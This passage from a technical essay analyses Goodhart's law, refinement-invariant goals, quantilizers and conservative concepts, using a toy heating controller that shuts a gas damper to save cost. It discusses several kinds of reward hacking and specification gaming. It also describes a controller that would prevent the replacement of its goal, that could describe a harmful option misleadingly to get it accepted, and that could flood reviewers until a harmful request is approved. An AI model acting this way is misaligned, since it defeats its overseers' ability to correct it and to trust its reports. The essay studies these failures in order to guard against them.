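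*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) tracks the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero and further optimization is useless. In the *strong* form, it becomes negative. The strong form occurs, for example, when the goal V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy is V plus an independent power-law error. If the error's density falls as x^-4, errors above a large threshold exceed it by half the threshold on average. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 11 to score 11 or more, and the options that do so score 16.5 on average. With V = 1, the error only has to be at least 10, and the average score is 16. Among the top scorers, worse options therefore tend to score higher.

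### Independence between error and value

If the error is independent of V, selection can't make the expected outcome worse than a random choice, even with heavy tails. An option with a higher V needs a smaller error in its favour to pass any threshold, so the threshold never favours low values. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives this result as an exercise and warns that an unbiased evaluator can do worse than chance if its errors depend on V.

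El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a thicker tail at lower values of the goal. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls without limit.

Light tails aren't enough either. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard bell curve. The error follows a bell curve with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outcomes with V in that interval. Kwa and colleagues say the average V among outcomes above the score threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because a higher V within the interval makes the threshold easier to reach, but they are right that the average no longer grows without limit.

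Measurements suggest that dependence between a reward model's errors and true quality matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found distributions mostly consistent with light tails. Yet Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing small reward models too hard lowers true quality, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on quality, although a stronger search might still find heavy tails.

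Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal V and the error e are independent. When V and e are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, the correlation among top scorers goes to zero but the expected V keeps rising, which they call the *benign* form. In another example, e is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when V is small, and the expected V falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail of e is lighter, so tail thickness alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

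### What carries over to a goal that is flat within a macrostate

The tie-breaker model is a special case of Majka and El-Mhamdi's jointly normal one. Their formula for the expected goal when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + k) / (a + b + 2k),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and k their covariance. Put c in place of the proxy and r in place of the goal. The error is then c − r, with a = 1, b = 3 and k = −1.5, and the formula gives −0.5·m, the same slope as before. Their reassuring result requires a to exceed b, which is false here.

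In the benign case, the proxy contains V, so selecting for the proxy also selects for V. But a search among realizations that satisfy the goal equally well selects for ease of production, which need not contain any part of V. Light tails then slow the loss but don't turn it into a gain. The independence result still applies, so a tie-breaker independent of r does no harm, whatever its tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's test, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers, is undefined when all the top scorers have the same score, so one has to look at the expected V instead. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but here the loss is bounded only if r is. A bound on U doesn't help, because U in the room never exceeds 1 and the controller still finds the split room.

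### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies the tail results to general-purpose AI. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't express their true goal as a formula, so they can't know the tail of the discrepancy between that goal and the training objective. Optimization stays useful only if this tail is thinner than the goal's. They think that is unlikely, because the discrepancy can grow in any direction the objective leaves unconstrained. They conclude that the strong form is a plausible default and that nobody can predict when further optimization will become harmful. They therefore call for limiting optimization, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity, but acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

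El-Mhamdi and Hoang's figures support part of this. For a proxy that correlates at 0.99 with the goal across ordinary options, their rough rule is to select no more strictly than the top 14% if the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. But if both are normally distributed, the same proxy remains informative down to about the top two in 100 billion. The ordinary correlation therefore gives almost no information about how strictly one can select before the proxy fails.

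But people who can't write a formula for V can often still judge individual cases, such as whether a room they are sitting in is comfortable. Designers could therefore compare the best of 10 candidates with the best of 100 and the best of 1,000. In the model, the bell curve and the power law give losses of 1.3 and 2.8 at 100 candidates, so enough trials would separate them long before the search reached a million. A few searches of that size would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million split room, so the test would fail there. Maier and colleagues' claim is thus convincing for sudden changes of regime but too strong for gradual losses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list early stopping and estimating the tail from a sample as open questions.

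The inference that an unknown tail makes harm the default is weaker. If errors are independent of value, even a heavy tail only returns the goal's expected value to its level without optimization. Outcomes worse than that require a particular dependence between error and value. Exotic realizations may well have this dependence, since a configuration nobody considered can easily be both simple to achieve and bad, but that has to be argued for each kind of goal.

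Limiting optimization is difficult because a designer who can't locate the point where it starts to fail can't calculate a safety margin from that point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, "Goldilocks' Law". For any limit on how much information a proxy carries about the true reward, however small, some proxy within that limit lets an agent improve on present performance, provided the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. This shows that a useful range exists, but not where it ends. A designer could keep the search within the range where people have already inspected the results.

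For a goal like "an average of 20 °C", such a limit has to apply to the tie-breaker, because the controller gains nothing by pushing U further. For example, it could stop comparing heating bills once it has found ten schedules that meet the goal. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of an ordinary distribution, generalize this idea. Where people know φ, V and the ordinary distribution, they can calculate the breaking point from how rare and how cheap the exotic realizations are. For a goal such as satisfied customers, nobody can list the realizations or estimate how many are exotic, so Maier and colleagues' claim is much harder to dispute.

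## Whether refinement invariance makes the exploitation more dangerous

The loss estimates for Goodhart effects assume a fixed description of the room. A refinement-invariant goal still applies as the description gets finer and the optimizer finds more ways to meet it. No published work appears to address directly whether this invariance adds danger. The closest literature is on software, where programmers have long known that a property can hold for an abstract specification and fail for a program that satisfies it. For goals, the argument has to start from the definitions, and a small invented example illustrates most of it.

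### Three ways to heat a room

Let G be the goal "the room averages 20 °C overnight". The controller assigns a value of 20 to any realization of G and subtracts its cost. An electric heater (option a) costs 10 and a gas heater (option b) costs 8, so the controller scores them at 10 and 12 and picks gas.

The gas heater's flue has a damper, which the controller's model leaves out. The damper is open on 99.9% of nights, and a gust shuts it on the other 0.1%. The hot exhaust then stays in the room, which saves gas but lets carbon monoxide build up. A refinement of the model splits b into b1, with the damper open, and b2, with the damper shut. The damper also has a motor, which the controller can now operate.

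| Option | Cost | Harm | Controller's score | Value to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: electric heater | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| b: gas heater, damper left to chance | 8 | 0.1 on average | 12 | 11.9 |
| b1: gas heater, damper open | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| b2: gas heater, damper shut | 3 | 100 | 17 | −83 |

(The cost of b is rounded. The exact average of its two versions is 7.995.)

Before the refinement, the controller picks b, and the expected harm is 0.001 · 100 = 0.1. The authors would have made the same choice. After the refinement, b1 and b2 both realize G and are both worth 20, so the controller compares only their costs and shuts the damper every night. The expected harm rises from 0.1 to 100, although the goal hasn't changed.

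Authors who learned about the damper would choose b1 and gain about 0.1 compared with b, but they lose about 95 when the controller acts on the same discovery.

### Finer description and finer control

The refinement gave the controller both a description of the damper and a motor to move it. London and Mohseni treat such changes separately. In their model, an agent can draw ever finer distinctions among states, but its list of acts stays finite because its control has limited precision. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a mathematical account of how an agent and its environment jointly determine the world, has a construction that fits the case without a motor. When the construction takes an agent from coarse worlds to finer ones, the agent chooses the coarse world and the environment determines the fine world within it. Without the motor, the controller chooses "gas" and the wind sets the damper's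 position.

A controller that knows about the damper but can't move it scores b at

0.999 · 12 + 0.001 · 17 = 12.005.

The controller still picks b, and the expected harm stays at 0.1. Knowledge does damage only if it helps the controller shift the odds. Suppose the damper shuts more often in high wind, and the controller can time the heating so that the damper has a 20% chance of shutting. The controller then gains about 1, and the expected harm rises to 20.

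The closest experimental parallel is a traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which varied how precisely a trained agent could set its actions. With finer actions, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. In the same paper, true reward sometimes drops suddenly as models get larger, much as the harm jumps when the controller gets the motor. These results support the claim that finer control under a fixed goal can be harmful. They don't isolate the effect of invariance, because the experiment had no comparison agent whose reward changed with its description of the traffic.

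### The refinement paradox in software

In formal methods, the mathematical study of program correctness, a programmer writes an abstract specification and then replaces it with a concrete program. The program *refines* the specification if it does only what the specification allows. This kind of refinement settles choices that the specification left open, whereas refining a model splits its states. Both occur in the heating example, where the controller splits b and then settles on one part.

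Safety properties, such as "the program never deletes a file", generally survive refinement, but security properties often do not. In an example from *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012), a visible value l should reveal nothing about a hidden value h. If the specification lets l take any value, a program that copies h into l satisfies the specification but reveals h. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) calls this the *refinement paradox* and attributes it to the way specifications leave choices open to ignore details, such as the order in which parts of a program run.

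Option b likewise leaves the damper's position unspecified, and the controller sets it while searching for savings. The room averages 20 °C in every realization of b, so that claim still holds. The claim that heating with gas is almost always harmless depends on how often each realization occurs, so it fails once something other than the wind sets the damper.

*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) gives an intuition close to the coarse-graining map, in which a specification allows several implementations to represent a single abstract value. It adds that "paradox" may be too strong a word, since refinement is only supposed to preserve the properties that a specification describes.

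The remedy in software is to name the desired property and require it of every refinement. If l must always differ from h, for example, a specification that lets l take any value fails before anyone writes the program. Likewise, the requirement "nobody breathes carbon monoxide, whichever realization of b occurs" would rule out b before anyone fitted a motor to the damper, but only if someone had thought of carbon monoxide. Even naming the property may not be enough. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) shows that methods for preserving security in programs that run one step at a time can miss leaks in programs whose parts run simultaneously, because those methods skip intermediate steps.

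The probabilistic rules in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness* suggest a milder requirement, that a refinement must establish each property with at least the probability the specification gives it. If b means "gas, with the damper open on at least 99.9% of nights", then shutting the damper every night does not refine b. A refinement-invariant goal has no such condition, so it gives the finer states the value of 20 without requiring the probabilities that made 20 reasonable.

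### Arguments that invariance adds danger

Under strict invariance, no discovery about b2 can lower its value. The composition U∘φ assigns b2 a value of 20 because the room averages 20 °C, whatever else is true of the air. Carbon monoxide can affect the controller's choice only through later temperatures, for instance if someone feels ill and opens the windows.

The cost of meeting the goal, meanwhile, can only fall. Let m_n be the lowest cost among the controllable options that realize G at level n. If a refinement adds options and removes none, then

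m_(n+1) ≤ m_n,

because the minimum over a larger set can't be higher. Splitting an option has the same effect, since the cheaper part costs no more than the average of the parts. The controller's best score, 20 − m_n, therefore never falls as its control gets finer. The harm done by the cheapest option has no such limit and can rise or fall at each step.

A controller that always adopts the cheapest option found so far is more likely to adopt a harmful one if harmful options tend to be cheaper. Suppose it finds 100 options in sequence, each with a 1 in 50 chance of being harmful. If harm is unrelated to cost, the k-th option is the cheapest so far with probability 1/k. The controller then adopts about five options on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2), and the chance that at least one is harmful is about 10%. If harmful options are always cheaper than harmless ones, the controller adopts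 the first harmful option that appears, and the chance is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. With 10,000 options, the chances rise to 18% and almost exactly 100%. Continued refinement therefore increases the risk in both cases, but much more slowly when harm is unrelated to cost.

An invariant goal also gives the controller no reason to consult anyone. If it asked the people who wrote G about b2 and they forbade it, the controller's best score would fall from 17 to 12, so asking can only lower its score. London and Mohseni recommend instead that an agent treat its utilities as hypotheses open to revision. The people who wrote G can follow this advice because they have values that G failed to express, but the controller has no values besides G.

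### Arguments that the fault lies elsewhere

The exploitation doesn't require refinement. Suppose the designers include the damper's position in the controller's model from the start but still score only the temperature. The description never changes, so invariance plays no role, yet b2 still beats b1 by 17 to 12. Any goal that ignores a variable has this flaw once an optimizer controls that variable and can save something by changing it.

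Giving up invariance doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Under the Jeffrey-Bolker averaging rule, b has to keep its value of 20, but its two parts may differ:

| Value of b1 | Value of b2 | Average, with weights 0.999 and 0.001 | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | −79.9 | 20 | b1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | b2 |
| 19.9 | 119.9 | 20 | b2 |

The rule permits all three rows. In the last one, the controller would shut the damper even if that cost far more than leaving it open. Only someone who knows what carbon monoxide does to people has a reason to prefer −79.9 to 119.9.

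A goal that has to be rebuilt for each new description can also stop referring to anything. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that learns a model of its environment and then searches the model for whatever its goal specifies. A specification such as "John Smith is healthy" may match no variable in that model. If the controller's new model had nothing matching "the room", every option would have the same value, and the controller would choose the cheapest one, no heating.

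Rebuilt goals can drift as well. When de Blanc fitted a map between two models of a corridor, his program reached several local optima, and a different map can produce a different translated goal. If each rebuild has a 95% chance of preserving the intended ranking of options, the ranking has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty rebuilds. An agent whose values depend on its description of the world could also have an incentive to adopt a description that raises its score. Strict invariance removes this incentive because redescribing a state never changes its value.

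Invariance also helps an auditor, because the goal ignores exactly those differences that φ removes. An auditor can take any quantity that people care about and ask whether it can change while φ(x) stays the same. Carbon monoxide, noise and humidity all can. If the controller can change that quantity, the auditor has found a possible exploit before it happens. A goal that changed with every refinement would need a new inspection each time. The test is limited because it covers only one named quantity at a time, so an auditor who had never heard of carbon monoxide would not have tested for it.

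Perhaps the best defence of invariance is that it preserves whatever the anchor level contains, including safeguards. If the goal had been "the room averages 20 °C and its air is safe to breathe", b2 would not have realized it and would have scored −3. No later theory of combustion could have made the controller drop the safety condition. On this view, the fault lies with the people who chose an anchor that left out something important. That is true, but every anchor leaves something out, and invariance makes those omissions permanent too.

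### Removing one factor at a time

The example combines four conditions: an anchor that leaves out the air, control over the damper, a harmful option that requires few resources, and no revision. Changing each one separately shows how much it matters.

| Change to the example | Controller's choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | b2 | 100 |
| The anchor also requires safe air | b1 | 0 |
| The controller can't move the damper | b | 0.1 on average |
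| b2 costs 9 instead of 3 | b1 | 0 |
| The value of b2 drops by 100 once people know its harm | b1 | 0 |

Each of these changes removes all or nearly all of the harm, so assigning invariance a fixed share of the 100 makes no sense, just as nobody can say how much of a fire is due to the spark and how much to the fuel. If any of the other three factors has been corrected, invariance adds no harm in this example. If none has, the harm is 100 with strict invariance and 0 with a timely revision.

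"Timely" matters because people who discover the harm only by suffering it can't avoid the first night's harm of 100, even if they can revise the goal. Over 30 nights, the harm totals 100 if they revise the goal after the first night and 3,000 if the goal can't change.

Refinement invariance is also a weaker property than it may seem, because it belongs to the goal and not to the controller that pursues it. Designers can leave G unchanged and still replace it with a second refinement-invariant goal that requires safe air. A controller that accepts such replacements is much less dangerous than one that does not. But a controller that plans ahead scores the replacement by its current goal. Under G, moving from b2 to b1 lowers the score by 5 every night, so the controller gains by preventing the replacement if it can do so with little loss to its score.

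Whether invariance is worse on balance depends on the quality of the revisions it rules out. Suppose each refinement has a probability h of revealing a cheap option with a harm of 100. A revision procedure catches a share r of these options, but with probability w it damages the goal, which costs L. Revision is then better than strict invariance if

100 · h · r > w · L.

With h = 1% and r = 90%, the left side is 0.9. If a damaged goal only leaves the room unheated, so that L is 20, revision is better when w is below 4.5%. If a damaged goal is as harmful as b2, so that L is 100, w has to be below 0.9%. Nobody appears to have measured these probabilities for a real system. De Blanc's several optima suggest automatic revision sometimes goes wrong, but the carbon monoxide case is still a reason to want some revision.

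### Invariance within a limited domain

A compromise is to carry the old value down only where people know that the old description still means what it used to mean. At level n, let D_n be the set of states for which they have established this. Then

U_n(x) = U(Φ_n(x)) if x is in D_n, and U_n(x) is undefined otherwise.

This is *limited-domain invariance*, which becomes strict invariance if D_n contains every state. A goal can't drift under this rule because the rule never assigns a new value, but it can leave a state without one. Dullien's partial abstraction map also has gaps, but the gaps here occur where the macroscopic description is accurate and the value hasn't been established. For example, a room with a shut damper can average 20 °C without anyone having shown that it is as good to be in as other rooms at 20 °C.

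In the example, D_n contains a and b1 but not b2. The controller scores a at 10 and b1 at 12, has no score for b2, and picks b1.

If an option has any chance of ending outside D_n, its expected utility is undefined, because one term in the average is missing. Option b ends outside D_n on one night in a thousand. Even an electric heater might have one chance in a million of producing some state that nobody has examined, so on a strict reading the controller could never do anything.

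One repair is to give every undefined state a default value d. The shut damper, b2, then scores d − 3 and loses to b1 whenever d is below 15. With d = 0, b2 scores −3, while b scores 11.985 and remains usable if the controller has no motor. With d = 20, the rule is the same as strict invariance in this example. A low default can also exclude harmless options. Suppose b3 recovers heat from the exhaust outside the room, costs 5 and is harmless. Until someone examines b3, the controller treats it like b2, and a saving of 3 is lost every night.

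De Blanc mentions another way to fill the gaps. Programmers give utilities to only some states of a model, and the agent generalizes to the rest. This can easily restore the original problem. Both a and b1 are worth 20 and produce a room at 20 °C, so the simplest generalization is that every room at 20 °C is worth 20, including the one with the shut damper.

An agent could instead keep several generalizations and look for disagreement among them. "Any room at 20 °C" and "any room at 20 °C with ordinary air" agree about a and b1 but disagree about b2. If the controller scores each option by the lowest value any generalization gives it, b2 gets 0 − 3 = −3 and the controller chooses b1. This works only if at least one generalization mentions the air. Listing every generalization that fits the few labelled cases doesn't solve this, because they would disagree about every new case, including harmless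 ones.

Reinforcement learning research has explored softer versions of the same idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening an agent's learning where the proxy reward is likely to be far from the true one, without withholding the reward completely. This method still needs an estimate of where the proxy is likely to be wrong, much as limited-domain invariance needs D_n.

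### Who settles the undefined cases

The controller is a poor judge of what belongs in D_n, because it can raise its best score from 12 to 17 by classing b2, a shut damper, as familiar. It has the same incentive if people decide but rely on its description of the options. It could accurately describe b2 as "a setting that keeps more of the heat in the room" without mentioning that the damper is shut.

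People who breathe the air have the right incentive, but they can't examine states one by one. They have to judge kinds of state, such as "gas heater with the damper open", and every kind is a coarse description. If a bird's nest blocks the chimney while the damper is open, the room still falls inside D_n but is as deadly as b2. D_n therefore has the same problem of exotic realizations, and a search that favours cheap heating would favour the blocked chimney for the same reason it favoured the shut damper.

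If D_n contains everything except a list of known hazards, it also includes any unknown hazard. Requiring states to resemble nights that people have already lived through is more likely to keep an unknown hazard out, but the test can compare only what the sensors record. A blocked chimney changes the exhaust flow and gas consumption, so a test that covered those quantities could detect it, but one that covered only the damper and the thermometer could not.

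Drawing the boundary exactly would take knowledge that G doesn't contain. A more detailed model of the heater might include the position of the damper and the colour of the paint, neither of which affects whether the room averages 20 °C. People would want the controller to ask about the damper but not the paint, because they know that exhaust can kill them and that paint colour is harmless. This preference can't be derived from the goal or the physics of heating, so a program that always knew when to stop and ask would already have much of the information missing from the goal.

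An inexact boundary can still be useful. If D_n also excludes heaters with unfamiliar paint, people have to answer a few pointless questions or give up a few harmless savings. In the example, caution costs 5 a night, because the controller can always use b1 instead of b2. Caution does more harm where familiar options are scarce. In a cold spell worse than either heater has faced, every way of keeping the room at 20 °C might lie outside D_n. Refusing to act would then leave people in a freezing room, so someone would have to choose among untested options.

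## Constraints on which realizations an optimizer may use

Once people know that the controller shuts the damper to save gas, the obvious response is to forbid shutting it. Such a rule removes some options but doesn't change how the optimizer searches the rest, so the result depends on which options are most similar to the forbidden ones.

### Exclusions and finer goals

Suppose the damper can stop at any position s from 0 (open) to 1 (shut), with a saving of 5s and a harm of 100s. The controller scores each position at 12 + 5s, while the authors value it at 12 − 95s. If a rule forbids a shut damper, the controller shuts it 99% of the way. Its score falls from 17 to 16.95, and the harm falls from 100 to 99. If the rule requires the damper to be at least half open, the controller sets it exactly half open, and the harm is 50.

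Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names this pattern. If a criterion ranks X highest and a designer adds a penalty meant to cover X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect this, which is that the agent was attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored well. Similar behaviours usually share the features that earned the score. The new optimum can also be unlike X. If blocking the chimney saved 4.9 a night, a rule that keeps the damper half open would lead the controller to block the chimney instead.

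A limit on how much the agent itself may move can fail in the same way. If it may move no more than 50 kilograms while filling the cauldron, it can build small helpers that flood the workplace. Something similar happened with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required part of each fleet's tonnage to stay out of battle as fuel tenders, and Eurisko proposed using warships as the tenders. At least two of its ideas led to changes in the rules.

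Dullien similarly compares a software defence that breaks one method of attack to a ban on one idiom in a programming language. The attacker works out another idiom once and can then reuse it. Dullien prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program.

The equivalent for the heater is a rule about effects, such as a limit on carbon monoxide in the room, which covers the damper, the chimney and any other route by which exhaust gets in. The controller will still go right up to the limit, so the limit has to be a level people would accept every night. A limit of 1 unit of harm puts the damper at s = 0.01, which is worth 11.05 to the authors, compared with 12 for an open damper.

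A limit on carbon monoxide makes the anchor level finer, because the goal now distinguishes rooms by their air as well as their temperature. It requires a carbon monoxide sensor and someone who knew one was needed. It fails when the optimizer next exploits a quantity that the goal still omits, such as noise.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how far an optimizer departs from ordinary choices, without anyone having to specify the hazard. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designers supply a *base distribution* over actions, for example one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that part.

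Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can multiply a probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and no harm is negative, then

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor's bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

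In the heating example, suppose the base distribution is gas heating with the damper left to chance. Its expected harm is 0.1, so with q = 0.01 the bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The top 1% consists of b2, with a base probability of 0.001, and enough of b1 to supply the other 0.009. The quantilizer therefore chooses b2 one time in ten, and its expected harm is 0.1 · 100 = 10. It reaches the bound exactly because all the harm in the base distribution falls within the part it keeps.

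| q | Chance of a shut damper | Expected harm | Controller's expected score | Expected value to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 12.005 | 11.905 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 | 12.05 | 11.05 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100 | 17 | −83 |

Here q = 1, which copies the base distribution, gives the best result. Selection can only make the result worse, because the one option that scores higher than b1 is harmful.

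Quantilization helps when the base distribution also contains good options that people use too rarely. Suppose 5% of ordinary nights use the harmless heat-recovery setting from the earlier example, which scores 15, and the damper still shuts on one night in a thousand. Copying the base distribution is then worth about 12.1 on average to the people who set the goal. Quantilizing with q = 0.05 is worth 13.0, but with q = 0.01 it is worth only 5.2. Choosing q well requires knowing roughly how common the good and bad options are.

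*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee in terms of an implicit reward I, which the stated goal U leaves out. The intended value is U + I. If I is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected intended value is at least its expected U minus k/q. In the example this gives 12.5 − 0.1/0.01 = 2.5, as in the table. Taylor proved that, under these assumptions, no other strategy has a better guarantee than the quantilizer with the corresponding q.

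The assumption about I matters. Suppose one base action in a thousand does 100 units of unmentioned harm and another does 100 units of unmentioned good. Their effects cancel, so the base distribution looks safe on average. But if the harmful action scores highest on U, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses it every time. Carey shows that when I has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. If I has neither limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

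Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, the agent had to drive a car out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right, so an ordinary reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In another, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the learner made it lean until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

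The quantilizers got better true results than the reward-maximizing learners on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players with the robot, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse with the car and the pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey points out that the trained programs only approximated true quantilizers and learned from samples of human play, without access to the full base distribution.

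A bound on the harm from one choice also does little to limit the harm from a long series of choices. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the heating controller quantilizes afresh each night with q = 0.01, it shuts the damper on an average of three nights in 30, for an expected harm of 300, and has a 96% chance of doing so at least once. It could instead draw one plan for the whole month from the top 1% of ordinary months. About 3% of ordinary months include a night with the damper shut, so every plan in the top 1% would include at least one, but the average would be only 1.04 such nights, for an expected harm of about 104.

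A satisficer may build a maximizer, but a quantilizer almost never will if people in the base distribution almost never do. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 applies log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, of selection in the measure discussed earlier, which is far too little to find the rarest realizations by sampling. But it may compress gas with a piston if people in the base distribution sometimes do.

### Where a base distribution could come from

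The most direct source is a record of what people have done, but a quantilizer uses only the rarest part of it. With q = 0.01, Carey's 3,835 recordings of people controlling the robot leave about 38 to learn from, and the 380 recordings of pinball would leave fewer than four.

A clean record also doesn't rule out rare failures. If the damper stayed open on all of 1,000 recorded nights, its rate of shutting could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The base harm could then be 0.3, and the bound at q = 0.01 would be 30.

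Designers could train a model to imitate people and fill the gaps in the record. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why such a model may be a weak base for a constraint. They study a different constraint, the Kullback-Leibler penalty discussed earlier, which penalizes an agent for diverging from the imitator. They worry that in an unfamiliar situation, the imitator doesn't know enough to rule out actions the people would never take. It therefore gives those actions some probability, which an optimizer can then amplify.

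They prove this for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the people and favours those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E, then maximizes the agent's reward. The variant's program needs only Δ extra bits to describe E, the reward and a search procedure, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two, so the ratio stays the same however long the imitator observes the people before E. After E, the agent can follow the reward-maximizing policy with a divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits.

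More data help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues show that this is extremely slow. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. In an experiment with a language model, they found that an agent did exploit its base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

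Quantilizers are less exposed to this route. If Δ is 100 bits, a single choice with q = 0.01 raises a probability of 2^−100 by at most 6.6 bits, so it stays negligible. But a quantilizer that makes a new selection at every step can gain 6.6 bits each time, so after 16 steps the bound no longer rules out the policy. Ordinary imitation errors are a more immediate danger. If people would never shut the damper but the model gives shutting it a probability of 0.001, the bound at q = 0.01 is 10 instead of 0.

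The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The difficulty of obtaining a base distribution seems enough to justify that judgement.

### Accepting only familiar realizations

Designers can also restrict the concept in the goal. A *conservative concept* of a comfortable room includes only rooms that closely resemble known examples of comfortable rooms, and the optimizer must avoid other rooms or ask about them. This is one way to draw the boundary that limited-domain invariance needs, but it requires a measure of resemblance.

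One simple measure records the lowest and highest value of each feature across the examples and accepts a new state if every feature lies within its range. For N independent examples, a new ordinary value of one feature falls inside the range with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1), whatever the distribution. With n independent features, the probability that an ordinary state passes is

((N − 1)/(N + 1))^n.

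With 1,000 recorded nights, an ordinary night passes 98% of the time if the rule checks 10 features, 82% if it checks 100, and 14% if it checks 1,000. Checking more features makes it harder for an exotic realization to pass, but it also makes the controller flag more ordinary nights.

Such a rule also doesn't restrict combinations of features. In a spin echo, each nucleus points in an ordinary direction, and only the match between directions and precession rates is unusual. An optimizer could also push every feature to the edge of its range at once. Suppose 100 features each have a standard deviation of 1 and an accepted range from −3 to 3. Ordinary states lie about 10 units (√100) from the average state, while the corners of the accepted region lie 30 units away.

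Limiting overall distance instead would exclude those corners. A limit of 12 units would accept more than 99% of ordinary states, but also a state in which 99 features are average and the carbon monoxide level is 12 standard deviations above normal. To weight carbon monoxide more heavily, someone would have to know that it matters more than the other 99.

Conservatism also excludes useful discoveries, which are often useful because nothing like them existed before. A conservative concept of a tone-detecting circuit, learned from human designs, would have excluded Thompson's evolved circuit.

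A controller can recover some of this loss by asking reviewers about unfamiliar options. If the heat-recovery setting saves 3 a night, approving it once saves 90 over a month, which could easily justify an inspection. But if reviewers wrongly approve 1% of harmful options, independently each time, a controller that submits 100 different harmful options, perhaps only because they are cheap, has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Designers can limit the number of requests, though this would miss more savings, or have reviewers treat a run of refusals as a sign that something may be wrong with the search.

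Cohen and colleagues suggest that deferral might also fix the imitator, by having it ask for help when it is uncertain. The agent's rule then changes from avoiding what a trusted person wouldn't do to avoiding what that person might not do. They argue that this would avoid the problem in theory, but an exact version is intractable, so they could not test it.

### Macro variables that each part of the system reveals

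Some macro variables are better choices than others. The split room meets the average-temperature goal because its hot half cancels its cold half. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when one agent's concepts are sure to be translatable into another's, and describes variables that are more robust in one respect.

A *latent variable* is one that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Let X_1 and X_2 be two parts of the world, such as two separated chunks of gas. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

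- *Mediation:* X_1 and X_2 are independent once Λ is known.
- *Redundancy:* each of X_1 and X_2 alone is enough to determine Λ.

For a gas in equilibrium, temperature approximately meets both conditions. A person can estimate it precisely from either chunk, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give them no further information about those in the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2 but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. X_1 and X_2 each carry the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. The converse also holds. Bob could use X_1 or X_2 itself as his latent, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if X_1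 and X_2 each determine it.

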